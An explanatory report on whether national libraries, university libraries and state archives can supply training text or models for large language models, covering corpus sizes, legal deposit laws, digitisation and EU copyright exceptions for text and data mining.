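# Public libraries and state archives as suppliers of AI training data and models

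## How language models get their text, and what a public supplier could offer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of existing text. Commercial developers take most of this text from the open web and add books that they have licensed, bought and scanned, or downloaded from pirate sites. Public libraries and archives have collected books, newspapers and government papers for centuries, and many have scanned a good part of what they own. Some now package the scanned material as datasets for AI developers, and a few have trained models themselves.

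### Pretraining, tokens and the size of a corpus

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each successive piece of a huge body of text, called the corpus. Training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to gradually improve its predictions. Later stages use far less text and teach the model to follow instructions.

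Language models process text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Developers split text differently, so their token counts are only roughly comparable. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) ran the token-splitting software of five well-known models over about a million scanned volumes from Harvard Library and got totals ranging from 248 billion to 311 billion tokens. An average volume came to about 250,000 tokens.

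The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained its two newest models on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens, each equivalent to about 130 million Harvard volumes. Mellum2, a smaller model, used about 10.6 trillion tokens, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) estimates that an average person has encountered about 350 million words by college age. DeepSeek's corpus is tens of thousands of times larger.

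The size of the corpus limits the size of the model. Hoffmann and colleagues established in 2022 that a developer with a fixed computing budget does best with roughly twenty tokens of text per parameter. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models only on Polish from before 1918, using a corpus of 3.1 billion words. That was enough for a model of 349 million parameters, tiny by present standards, at 19.2 distinct tokens per parameter. The project also trained larger models, but had to repeat the same text. By the same rule, Harvard's collection would support a model of about 12 billion parameters. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, though it uses only 49 billion of them for any one token.

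### The usual commercial sources

Nearly every developer starts from the public web, using either its own crawler (a program that copies pages automatically) or a ready-made crawl such as Common Crawl. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that this source is close to saturation and that developers have added their own users' conversations and uploads, archives licensed from news publishers and online platforms, text that people write to order, and synthetic text generated by other models. Synthetic text is no longer a minor source. Arcee, the company behind the Trinity models, drew 17 trillion training tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix, and its data contractor generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly by rephrasing web pages (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

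Books are the most important source here because they are what libraries have. For years the easiest way to get them in bulk was a shadow library, an online collection that distributes copyrighted books and papers without permission. Researchers thought little about it at the time. As The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* recounts, they took passages from Wikipedia, Reddit and sometimes pirated book repositories because they needed tokens. Meta trained its first two Llama models on the Books3 corpus, which, according to *Massively More Training Text*, no lawful channel now offers.

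The other way is to buy the books. Carolan's *Why are AI firms bulk buying and pulping books?* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which an Anthropic executive described "Project Panama" as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world". Destructive scanning means cutting off a book's spine so that a machine can scan the loose pages. The project came to light through documents unsealed in copyright litigation, which The Washington Post reported on in January 2026. Press stories the following summer claimed that AI firms were shredding the last copies of rare old books. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), a blog essay that tries to separate the documented project from these later claims, found almost no verifiable sourcing for the rare-book story. The one purchase request it describes in detail, a list of 3,001 titles sent to a Dutch antiquarian bookseller, consisted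 mostly of academic books from 2020 and 2021. If that list is typical, buyers want recent scholarship, which is the material libraries find hardest to supply.

Outsiders know about Panama only because of a lawsuit. Companies usually disclose little about their training data. Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. The companies averaged 31 per cent on how they acquired their data and 15 per cent on basic properties of the data, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight of the thirteen scored zero on those properties. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed. *DeepSeek-V4*, typical of fairly open technical reports, lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents but names no collection. DeepSeek releases the model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, but this does not oblige it to reveal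 the training data.

The usual explanation for not disclosing training sources is fear of being sued. Anthropic settled one case over books, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and a developer that lists its sources provides evidence for future plaintiffs. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack et al., 2025) observes that public-interest projects also cite the threat of litigation, so a public body will not necessarily be more open than a company. But fear of litigation cannot be the full explanation, because IBM operates under the same law and scored 100 per cent on both data measures. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the rest, probably because corporate customers ask questions about legal risk that consumers do not.

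This process loses provenance, the record of where a text came from, who made it, and on what legal terms the developer obtained it. Without that record, an author cannot tell whether a model learned from their book, and an auditor cannot tell whether the corpus contains the questions used to test the model. Provenance also matters for security. In data poisoning, an attacker plants text in a training corpus to make the resulting model misbehave. Anyone can publish a web page, but adding a forged volume to a library's nineteenth-century collection is much harder.

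### Who the public suppliers are

National libraries are the most obvious candidates. In many countries, legal deposit obliges publishers to give them copies of what they publish, and electronic deposit extends this duty to digital publications and websites. More than half of the members of the Conference of European National Librarians (CENL) are legal deposit libraries. Norway's national library has gone furthest with scanning. Brygfjeld, who advises the library on AI, writes in *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* (2025) that it has digitised nearly all books ever published in the country, along with large portions of its newspapers and journals.

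University libraries have no such legal claim on publishers but often have very large historical collections. Harvard's scans date from a partnership with Google Books that began in 2006. State archives, by contrast, keep mostly unpublished records that governments and courts produce. Some publicly funded bodies, typically university groups and national computing centres, build models without owning a collection and depend on a library or archive for text.

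Libraries already supply AI developers, whether or not they choose to. Melissa Terras, a scholar of digital cultural heritage, complains in Oehlschläger and Wenzel's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Cultural Heritage* (2025) that bots scrape openly licensed collections to feed AI systems without credit or payment, often crippling the libraries' websites. She wants libraries to resist AI companies that offer money for privileged access, and warns of "library-washing", in which a company borrows a library's good name. Supplying data through public institutions could mainly improve developers' reputations rather than their habits.

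### Three ways of supplying

A library can supply text deliberately by releasing a dataset. It turns scans into text with optical character recognition (OCR) software, attaches catalogue information, and puts the files online. The model case is Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative, which Library Innovation Lab (2024) launched at Harvard Law School to help libraries and government agencies share their collections. In 2025 it published 983,004 volumes, or 242 billion tokens, all in the public domain, meaning that copyright no longer protects them or never did. Cargnelutti and colleagues at first released the text under a noncommercial licence, asked users for contact details, and held back the page images. They hoped these small obstacles would help build a community with shared norms, but the obstacles also make the dataset less useful to the companies whose habits a public supplier might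 hope to change.

A library or archive can instead let researchers use data that stays in the institution. Users work on site or through a secure connection and take away the results of their analysis. CENL's *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026), a call for European national libraries to describe what they offer, counts such controlled access as a form of dataset alongside bulk downloads. Harvard similarly lets members of the university use the whole collection of more than a million volumes, including those it could not release.

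The remaining option is to train a model and release its weights, which gives the public what the model has learned without releasing the books. Training from scratch is expensive, so a library may prefer a warm start, which means continuing to train an existing model on new text. The library then inherits the effects of whatever data the original developer used, disclosed or not. In its 2025 budget, Norway's parliament asked the National Library to provide language models. It set aside 20 million kroner for the library's own organisation and computing, and another 20 million for time on the national computing infrastructure. Brygfjeld concedes that these sums are small compared with those of the technology giants.

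Copyright largely determines which of these a library can choose. A library can put public domain works straight into a dataset, but it needs a legal basis for using works still in copyright. One is a text and data mining exception, which allows copying for computational analysis without the rights holder's permission. In the European Union, rights holders can opt out by stating that a work may not be mined, except where the mining is for scientific research. Another is an extended collective licence, which is negotiated by an organisation representing rights holders and by law also covers those who never joined the organisation.

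### Why public supply makes economic sense

Digitisation is a large fixed cost, because someone has to fetch, scan, process and catalogue each volume before anyone can use it. Baack and colleagues list the expense of digitising paper and unreliable metadata among the main obstacles to openly licensed training data. Once the scans exist, reusing them takes comparatively little time or money. Harvard's team needed at least fifteen days, much of it spent waiting in queues, to retrieve from Google's servers a collection that Google and the library had been building since 2006.

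Several AI companies can also use the same scan. When each buys and cuts up its own copy of a textbook to scan it, they pay several times for a single text. A public scan, paid for once, would serve them all. But a company may not want its rivals to have the same books, and private scanning gives it exclusive use of its scans. Sharing also does not supply recent monographs when a library's collection is mostly old, and about 60 per cent of Harvard's dates from between 1820 and 1920.

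The case for a public supplier is strongest for small languages, because companies have little reason to invest where there are few customers. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) presents an open corpus and model for South African languages. The corpus contains about 2.5 billion training tokens of Afrikaans and about 800,000 of isiNdebele, which would fit in three or four Harvard volumes. A national library that scans everything in its language may well hold more of it than the web does, and a government can decide that the result is worth paying for. Brygfjeld makes this case for the Norwegian effort, asking whether the country can risk depending entirely on technology companies on other continents whose models mirror English-speaking cultures. In *The Battle for Data* (2026), Biga argues that where copyright rules make digitising local archives impossible or too risky, a country gives up the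 chance of models that reflect its own culture. Meta, which would benefit from looser copying rules, funded that work.

Two things weaken the case. First, commercial developers already work on other languages. DeepSeek enlarged its multilingual corpus for its latest models, and Arcee's contractor generated about a trillion synthetic multilingual tokens. Second, a library can only scan what people have written, and Brygfjeld admits that some of the Sami languages of northern Norway have too little digital text to train on.

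Public supply might replace some of commercial developers' scraping, add to it, or leave it unchanged. It replaces scraping if a developer stops taking some text from the web or from pirated and purchased books because a library offers something as good on clear terms. It adds to scraping if the developer uses the library's text and keeps everything else. It changes nothing if developers ignore the offer or if bots had already taken the text. Only replacement does much for provenance, since adding a well-documented source to a corpus doesn't remove the pirated ones. Replacing a whole corpus is not feasible, since Harvard's release amounts to less than one per cent of what DeepSeek used. Replacement is less obviously impossible for books alone, or for Norwegian text.

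## How national libraries and state archives acquire their collections

A library can replace some of a developer's sources only if it holds the text in a usable form. Legal deposit is a main source of national libraries' recent holdings, so each country's deposit law largely determines which recent publications its library has and whether they arrive on paper or as digital files. State archives get their holdings from government offices and courts, under quite different rules.

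### What publishers must hand over

Francis I introduced legal deposit in France in 1537. Modern laws differ in who must deposit, what counts as a publication, and whether the library can ask for the digital file as well as the paper copy.

Norway has one of the broadest legal deposit laws. According to the National Library of Norway's *Legal deposit*, it covers everything that anyone makes generally available in the country, in any medium, from newspapers and e-books to posters and broadcasts. It covers works made abroad only if they are for a Norwegian publisher or audience. Both the publisher and the printing house must deposit copies, although the library can put the whole duty on one of them. The library usually asks for three copies of a physical item and one of a digital document, no later than the day of publication. The depositor pays, but the library may refund very high production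 costs.

For AI, the most valuable part of Norway's legal deposit duty covers digital print source files, from which printing houses print books and newspapers. These files contain the exact text, whereas text extracted from scanned pages includes OCR errors.

In the United Kingdom, the Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003 requires publishers to deliver a copy of every printed work to the British Library at their own expense within a month of publication. Five other libraries can request a copy within a year: the national libraries of Scotland and Wales, the university libraries of Oxford and Cambridge, and the library of Trinity College Dublin. If a publisher fails to deliver, a library can ask a court to order delivery or make the publisher pay the cost of obtaining the missing copy. When a work appears in several media, the publisher has to deposit only one version, which under the Legal Deposit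 Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013 is the printed one unless the publisher and the library agree otherwise. If a novel comes out both on paper and as an e-book, the British Library therefore gets the e-book file only with the publisher's consent.

The United States has a weaker system. Copyright owners must send the Copyright Office two copies of a work within three months of its publication. The Library of Congress selects from these and from copies submitted for copyright registration. Online-only works are exempt unless the Office demands them, which it can do for some categories, such as journals and e-books. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in *Valancourt Books v. Garland* that the government could not demand physical copies from a small publisher without paying for them.

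### When the same text exists on paper and as a file

Sweden's national library, Kungliga biblioteket, collects physical documents under a 1993 law and electronic material under a 2012 law. The 1993 law takes precedence, so if a publisher issues a work in both forms, the library can claim only the physical one. The library explains this problem in *Analys och förberedelse för en bredare användning av Kungl. bibliotekets språkmodeller*, a 2026 report to the Swedish government.

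A newspaper publisher lays out each edition on a computer and sends the file to a printing house. The library receives a printed copy but has no legal right to the file, so its staff scan the paper and run OCR to recover text that the publisher already had in digital form. This work is publicly funded, and its output is worse than the publisher's file.

The same gap excludes e-books and audiobooks that also have a printed edition. The library also cannot require broadcasters to include subtitles when they deposit television programmes. Kungliga biblioteket estimates that it holds hundreds of thousands of hours, and probably more than a million, of sound and video without accompanying text. Recordings without transcripts are of little use for training the kind of speech recognition software the library has built.

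The electronic law brings in a good deal of material, including articles from media companies' websites, some podcasts and documents that professional media publish only online. Government agencies already have to deliver their electronic publications even when the library has the paper version. Extending that rule to everyone would fix most of the problem, and a 2021 government inquiry, SOU 2021:32, proposed a legal basis for this. Five years later the proposal was still under preparation in the government offices. Kungliga biblioteket wants the government to adopt a modernised law and fund a national digitisation programme. If it received the files directly, it could use its scanners mainly for historical material.

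Since 2022, publishers in Spain have had to deliver the digital version of a book, newspaper or magazine together with the printed copy. José Luis Bueren of the Spanish national library reports the first results in CENL's *Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025), a collection of papers on electronic deposit by European national librarians. The library had received digital files for 40,000 books and 70,000 copies of newspapers, compared with 3,135 and 19,828 a year earlier. Bueren lists full compliance among the remaining challenges. Estonia also collects print-ready files, and no longer has to digitise anything published since 2017.

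Estonia's national library guesses, from an initial analysis, that AI produced 12 per cent of the Estonian book market in 2023. It gives such books an ISBN if they meet the usual criteria and can count as national heritage. A developer might turn to a library to avoid machine-written text, but a library that collects everything will collect that text too, and the developer may be unable to exclude it unless someone labels it.

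### Collecting the web

Most deposit libraries collect websites with a crawler instead of waiting for publishers to deliver them. The French national library's web archive goes back to 1996, and a 2006 law made collecting the French web part of its legal deposit mission. By 2025 the archive contained more than 50 billion web addresses and 2.3 petabytes of data. Spain periodically crawls its national and regional domains (.es, .cat, .gal and .eus) and collects a smaller set of chosen sites every day. In the UK, a library's crawler can legally request a page by visiting it, and the publisher's server must respond automatically. The library must give the publisher a month's notice before collecting pages behind a login.

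A developer with its own crawler already has much of the current web, so these archives would mostly add pages that have since changed or disappeared. Crawlers also miss works that publishers sell through online shops, subscriptions or streaming services. To collect such works, France passed a law in 2021 that extends deposit to all born-digital documents. The law requires publishers to supply files without copy protection, along with catalogue data, but in 2025 the culture ministry was still drafting the decree that would put it into effect. In the meantime, voluntary agreements had brought in almost 2,000 e-books, while French publishers produce around 80,000 a year. Belgium included digital publications in its law in 2018 but also lacked the necessary decree in 2025. Germany extended its mandate to online publications in 2006 and built automated systems to receive them. CENL reports that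 Germany's national library had collected 16 million by June 2024.

### What a library may do with a digital deposit

British law is especially strict about digital deposits. The 2003 Act prohibits libraries and their readers from using, copying, lending or passing on a non-print deposit except as regulations allow. Under the 2013 regulations, each library may show a given work on only one terminal at a time. Readers must wait at least seven days to see a newly delivered online work, and a copyright owner who shows that access would unreasonably harm its interests can have the work withheld for renewable periods of up to three years. According to the Agency for the Legal Deposit Libraries' *User access*, anyone can search the catalogue remotely, but the content is available only on the libraries' premises. At Cambridge University Libraries, readers may not download, email, copy and paste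 or photograph the text, but they may print one chapter or 5 per cent of a book, whichever is greater.

A researcher cannot assemble a training corpus under these conditions. The regulations let a deposit library use the material for its own non-commercial research, which might cover training a model in-house. But the library may transfer or lend the files only to other deposit libraries (with a special arrangement for Scottish legal publications), so it could not supply them to a developer. These restrictions apply only to non-print deposits. Printed books are subject to ordinary copyright law but not to the terminal rule, so the non-print version of a work, which would be easier to use for AI, is more restricted than the printed one.

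Other countries are somewhat more flexible. The National Library of Norway makes digital deposits available for research and documentation through university, college and public libraries, and controls access with user licences. France allows researchers to consult protected works only inside the national library and other authorised libraries. In Estonia, publishers decide how open their deposits are. By default, deposits can be read only on computers in five libraries, with copying to external media disabled. The Estonian library must also make its deposits available to researchers as a corpus of the language, but its representative concedes in CENL's collection that it has not yet found a way to do so.

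### How much has been digitised

Norway is far ahead in digitisation. Its national library has digitised nearly all the country's books and around 85 per cent of the newspapers ever published there, working from legal deposit copies, according to *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024). The paper's project assembled 492,281 copyrighted books, about 18 billion words, for an experiment in training Norwegian models. Some scans were too poor to use, and some paywalled newspaper articles had never reached the library, so the project made separate agreements with two broadcasters and two large newspaper groups.

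Sweden's national library, Kungliga biblioteket, has digitised only 3 to 4 per cent of its holdings. Comparing this figure with those of other countries overstates the difference somewhat, because it covers the library's entire stock, including manuscripts, maps and recordings as well as books and newspapers. The library still acknowledges that other countries are much further along, but notes that even this small share is one of the largest bodies of digitised text in Swedish. The risk is that researchers and developers will work with whatever happens to be digitised instead of what they most need.

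Deposit law alone does not explain the gap between Norway and Sweden. Both national libraries have received printed books and newspapers for generations, but Norway also paid for a national programme to scan them. France spent heavily on digitisation in the 2010s, and staff at the French national library told the Swedish team that much of the library's present AI work builds on that spending. A government that wants to supply AI developers soon therefore depends mostly on scanning decisions made ten or more years ago. Better deposit law mainly improves the supply of future publications.

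### State archives

State archives hold ministry files, court papers, tax registers and census returns, most of which exist nowhere else. In the UK, government departments select the records worth keeping and must normally transfer them to The National Archives by the time the records are twenty years old. Library and archive laws can overlap online. For example, the National Library of Norway's *Web Archiving* explains that public bodies' websites come under both the Legal Deposit Act and the Archives Act.

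Many records stay closed long after transfer because they contain personal information or concern matters such as national security. The census of England and Wales stays closed for 100 years and the American one for 72, so the public first saw the 1950 US census in 2022. European and British data protection law covers living people, and archivists therefore have to consider whether anyone named in a medical file or criminal case could still be alive. Checking the files takes a great deal of staff time.

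An archive that opens a file by accident can withdraw it from the reading room, but not from a model already trained on it, and models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. Archives therefore have good reason to release only material that is plainly safe, which usually means material that is old or that the state always intended to be public.

Sweden's national archives have digitised only about 7 per cent of their holdings, and the government's 2026 budget gave them extra money. The Swedish Institute for Language and Folklore, which holds dialect recordings and folklore material, has 36.2 per cent of its collections in digital form but has made only 9.8 per cent available digitally.

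The UK's National Archives have digitised more than 80 million images, starting with the censuses of 1861 to 1891. The National Archives' *licensing our records* notes that these collections tend to focus on genealogy. This is probably partly because the winning bidder for a digitisation project pays all the costs of bringing it online, and family-history companies have customers for census returns. But lists of names, ages and occupations do little to teach a language model how to write, and images of handwritten pages must be transcribed before they can be used as text.

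### What archives now offer AI developers

The UK National Archives' legal data (legislation and court judgments) is the part of its collection closest to being useful for AI. DSIT's *National Data Library* (2026), an update from the UK's technology department, included this data in a January 2026 list of five pilot projects. The department hopes that better AI legal guidance will help small businesses, which it says lose £13.6 billion a year by failing to deal with legal problems. Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) reports that the first phase ended in April and showed that the data was already close to ready for AI.

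This project focuses less on training than on testing the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an AI application query an outside database while answering a question. The team decided against building its own legal chatbot because the largest AI companies were already working on the same problem with far more money. Early evidence, including a hackathon with 40 lawyers, policymakers and engineers, suggested that the protocol makes answers significantly better. It also suits an archive because the records stay where they are and the archive can correct or withdraw them. But it doesn't reduce developers' dependence on other sources for pretraining data.

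A second British plan, proposed by the government, is the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where AI companies and others could buy licences to digitised cultural material. According to the Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026), the pilot would start with 12 institutions, including The National Archives and the National Library of Scotland. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, called public collections a "gold-mine" for AI companies but said that institutions lacked the trust and incentives to open them up.

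The Exchange was still under development in July 2026, according to *Creative Content Exchange*, a page from UKRI, the public research funder backing it. It is meant to be commercially independent by 2030. A grant scheme, described in the UK Government's *R&D MAP Creative Content Exchange pilot*, will help early suppliers prepare their content and join by May 2027.

The British Copyright Council, which represents rights holders, objects that the pilot licenses only public domain works and so falls far short of a real market. It also worries that a badly designed exchange could compete with creators who license their own work. Charging for public domain material is also difficult because Harvard gives its public domain books away. A British institution would have to offer something developers cannot get free, such as unique records, better scans or more reliable catalogue data. State archives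 may be better placed to do this than libraries, since nobody else has their records.

### A copy without the rights

Legal deposit gives a library a copy of a work and leaves the copyright with its owner. Gilles Pécout, who heads the French national library, says this in CENL's collection and sees two options for AI, which are that the library confines the use of deposited works to its own premises and servers, or that France creates a new system for paying authors and publishers. Archives face a similar limit, because a ministry's files often include letters and reports by outsiders who never gave up their copyright.

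Norway's national library has scanned nearly everything in its collection, but it still needed permission to show copyrighted books to the public. The *Bookshelf agreement* with Kopinor, which represents Norwegian rights holders, lets the library put copyrighted books published up to 2005 online. Training models on the scans, or supplying them to developers, needs a separate legal basis.

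## What copyright law lets a library do with the works it holds

Training a model on a book requires copying it, and copyright gives authors and publishers the exclusive right to authorise copies. A library that wants to train on books still in copyright therefore needs either a licence or an exception. In the European Union the relevant exceptions come from the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which member states have written into their own laws.

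### The two European mining exceptions

The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, including public libraries and archives, copy works to mine them for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company building a commercial product, copy works for mining unless the rights holder has opted out. Both articles require lawful access, which a user gets by buying a work, subscribing to it or finding it freely available online.

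| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Opt-out by the rights holder | No effect | Binding |
| Keeping the copies | For research, including checking results, in secure storage | Only for as long as the mining requires |
| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | Enforceable |

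These exceptions let a library make copies but not publish them or put them online. They don't entitle authors to payment.

### One deposited novel, from the shelf to a company's product

Suppose a Stockholm publisher brought out a novel in 1998 and delivered a printed copy to Sweden's national library. The author is still alive. The library now wants to scan the book, train a model on it and thousands of other books, and release the weights for anyone to use.

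Scanning carries the least legal risk. Article 6 of the directive lets heritage institutions copy works in their permanent collections to preserve them, and Article 3 covers copies made for mining. Legal deposit also seems to count as lawful access. Jan Rosén, an emeritus professor of law at Stockholm University, takes this view in one of two legal opinions that Kungliga biblioteket commissioned for its 2026 report, and he extends it to unpublished letters and manuscripts that people have left with the library. But he adds that if access rests on an exception with conditions, those conditions still apply. This could be a problem in a country such as France, where researchers may consult protected deposits only inside authorised libraries.

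The law on training is less certain, because a court could decide that building a language model goes beyond "mining". The Court of Justice of the European Union received its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, from a court in Budapest. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini models and of reproducing them in chatbot answers. Two of the four questions the Budapest court referred concern training. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* calls the applicability of Article 4 to training a "billion-euro question" but describes its connection to the facts of this case as spurious.

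Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the court on the case, largely agreed about the facts in his opinion of 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommends declaring both training questions inadmissible. Nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the press publishers' right covers. He adds, for completeness, that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

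The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) accepts that training involves reproducing protected works, as *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) had argued it may. But it concludes that the exception covers these copies. It also rejects the argument that the three-step test demands a narrower reading. This test, which comes from international treaties, requires exceptions to apply to special cases, leave the normal exploitation of a work intact and cause rights holders no unreasonable harm.

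Article 3 relies on the same definition of mining, so Szpunar's reasoning should protect the library too. However, KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he would exclude plainly illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have only begun deliberating, and if they follow his main advice, they will not rule on training at all.

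Releasing the weights is the most disputed step. If the weights contain a copy of the novel, publishing them distributes the novel, which Article 3 doesn't allow. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court considered whether a model can contain a copy of a work, in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics, largely word for word, in answer to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, that this was legally a reproduction, and that the mining exception did not cover it because memorising a text goes beyond analysing it. The ruling was open to appeal.

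A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It held that the weights of an image generator were not an "infringing copy" of the photographs it was trained on, because the model did not store them. Getty obtained permission to appeal. The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, and they also made different findings of fact, since the Munich court had the lyrics as evidence. Szpunar treats the trained model and its training as separate questions. An EU-wide answer on the model may have to wait for a case that depends on it.

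For the Stockholm novel, much therefore depends on what the model can reproduce. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised large parts of the first Harry Potter novel but very little of most other books they tested. A model is much less likely to memorise a forgotten novel that appears once in the corpus than a bestseller that thousands of web pages quote. The library could test for memorisation before releasing the model, and a court that followed the Munich ruling would then look at the results for each book.

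Finally, a company downloads the weights and builds a customer service product. The company has never copied the novel, so it needs no permission if the weights do not contain it. The legal risk falls mainly on the library, because the publisher could argue that a model released for business use was never "for scientific research". The closest precedent is *Kneschke v LAION*. LAION, a German non-profit, had downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke to check it against its caption while compiling a free dataset of links to billions of captioned images. As the law firm Revera recounts, the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 because LAION could rely on the research exception. Companies also used the dataset, but this did not change the court's decision.

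The Hamburg appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. It found that the Article 4 exception also protected LAION, because the photo agency had written its ban on automated use in ordinary language that machines could not read in 2021. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The case is encouraging for libraries, but it concerned the preparation of a dataset, and neither court had to decide whether training and releasing a model is research. If a court decided that it was not, the library would have to rely on Article 4 and remove the novel if the publisher had opted out.

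### The Swedish legal opinions

Section 15 b of the Swedish Copyright Act implements Article 3. Kungliga biblioteket asked Rosén and two lawyers at the firm Delphi, Helene Andersson and Henrik Bengtsson, whether the library read the section correctly, whether the type of model mattered, and whether the section also covered research commissioned by an outside body. The opinions, dated May 2026, favour the library on all three questions. The library instructed Delphi's lawyers to assume lawful access, so Rosén's opinion carries more weight on that point.

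Both opinions had to work out what "scientific research" means. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* points out that EU law has given it special treatment since 1992 but hardly defines it. The Swedish text of Article 3 mentions only "research purposes", but the English, French and German versions specify scientific research, and both opinions adopt that stricter meaning. They draw on European Data Protection Board guidelines, which expect research to be methodical, ethical, verifiable and independent, to aim at general knowledge, and to be capable of adding something new. Delphi's lawyers draw the line between producing knowledge and direct commercial exploitation, so applied research qualifies.

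A client who commissions research and frames the question may compromise the researchers' independence. Delphi's lawyers think the exception still applies if the work keeps its scientific integrity and no commercial client controls the results or has exclusive access to them. Rosén adds that the library must keep full scientific control and that a sponsor may not see the results before others do. The library says it meets these conditions. Someone with a doctorate leads every project, and the library publishes the finished models openly.

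The two opinions differ over generative models, which produce new text, although the library describes the opinions as clear and unanimous. Delphi's lawyers hold that the type of model makes no difference in principle. Rosén agrees that, on a strict reading of section 15 b, the library could lawfully train a generative model. But the section does not cover copies of protected works that the model might produce, and he concludes that in practice the library would need the rights holders' permission even to use the model on its own premises. He says the library may also develop models trained to follow instructions, to summarise, explain or modernise texts, but it must either design them so that they cannot reproduce protected text or obtain permission.

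Delphi's lawyers also rely on the kind of models the library makes today, which they describe as useful for description and prediction but not for advanced generation. These models correct OCR errors, recognise names and classify texts. The opinions therefore give firm support to tools for working with a collection, but much weaker support to a Swedish competitor to commercial chatbots.

Organisations representing authors and publishers, including the Swedish textbook authors' association and the newspaper publishers' association, consider the law uncertain and worry about the consequences of models trained on their members' work. Several have sent the library formal opt-outs. The library replies that these have no effect because it relies only on section 15 b. It therefore has no fallback for those works if a court disagrees. As far as the library knows, no Swedish court has tested the section.

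The library's plans may also go beyond what counts as research. The government asked it to prepare its models for wider use across the public sector. The library proposes to supply them, through commissioned research, to an AI workshop that the Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency run for other authorities. A court could reasonably question whether building a model for a tax office's daily work is research. The opinions partly answer this, since they treat the use of a finished model as free of copyright restrictions if the model neither contains nor generates protected text. A February 2026 report from the European Parliament also supports the library by urging the Commission not to restrict scientific work by heritage institutions. The report isn't binding, and it also calls for stronger rights for creators.

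### Why public developers avoid the research exception

Few public developers have been as bold as the Swedish library. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026), by Drabczyk and Tarkowski of the digital rights organisations Centrum Cyfrowe and Open Future, draws on eight interviews with people from seven European projects, six of which build language models. All but one of the projects relying on the mining exceptions chose to follow the stricter rules of Article 4, although they qualified as research institutions. The sample is small, and Drabczyk and Tarkowski set out to defend the research exception, but they report what the projects decided, and several projects gave the same reason.

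Public funders often require a model that businesses can adopt, and many developers infer that training such a model cannot count as scientific research under Article 3. Research institutions alone built PLLUM, a family of Polish models, but they chose Article 4, which allows opt-outs, because the ministry behind the project wanted companies to use the result. SOOFI, a German consortium, began under Article 3 and switched to Article 4. OpenEuroLLM, which covers the official EU languages, assumes that Article 3 applies but still tries to respect opt-outs. Some projects also fear for their reputation. A team collecting climate publications honours opt-outs so that no later ruling can "force us to reevaluate everything".

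This caution may be excessive, since the courts in the LAION decisions did not treat commercial reuse as disqualifying. But a developer that wrongly assumes it can ignore Article 4 may have to retrain its model, while a developer that follows it unnecessarily loses only some of its text. Caution is therefore sensible for a project with a single grant, even if the law turns out to be permissive.

Complying with Article 4 is difficult, though, because rights holders have no standard way to opt out. Some use robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid, while others put a sentence in their terms of use, and the two can conflict. One interviewee estimated that filtering out written opt-outs would use a significant part of the project's computing budget. Biga, whose research Meta funded, defends the opt-out as a workable compromise but agrees that it needs standardised,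 machine-readable notices.

Article 4 also makes a corpus harder to reuse, because developers must delete their copies when the mining ends. Under either article, it is uncertain whether a corpus may be shared. The HPLT project spent €6 million cleaning web text and produced 50 terabytes in 200 languages, but it is unclear whether it may share the result with other researchers. The directive clearly lets a library keep a training corpus to check its research, but it is much less clear whether an outside auditor may inspect a copy. This limits how open even a willing public developer can be.

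Some projects do not rely on the copyright exceptions. Pleias, a French company, trains only on openly licensed and public domain texts, partly to protect itself against changes in the law. GPT-NL, a Dutch model, combines such material with text from publishers who share in its revenue. Its developers left out Wikipedia because its licence requires people to release adaptations on the same terms, and nobody knows whether a model is an adaptation.

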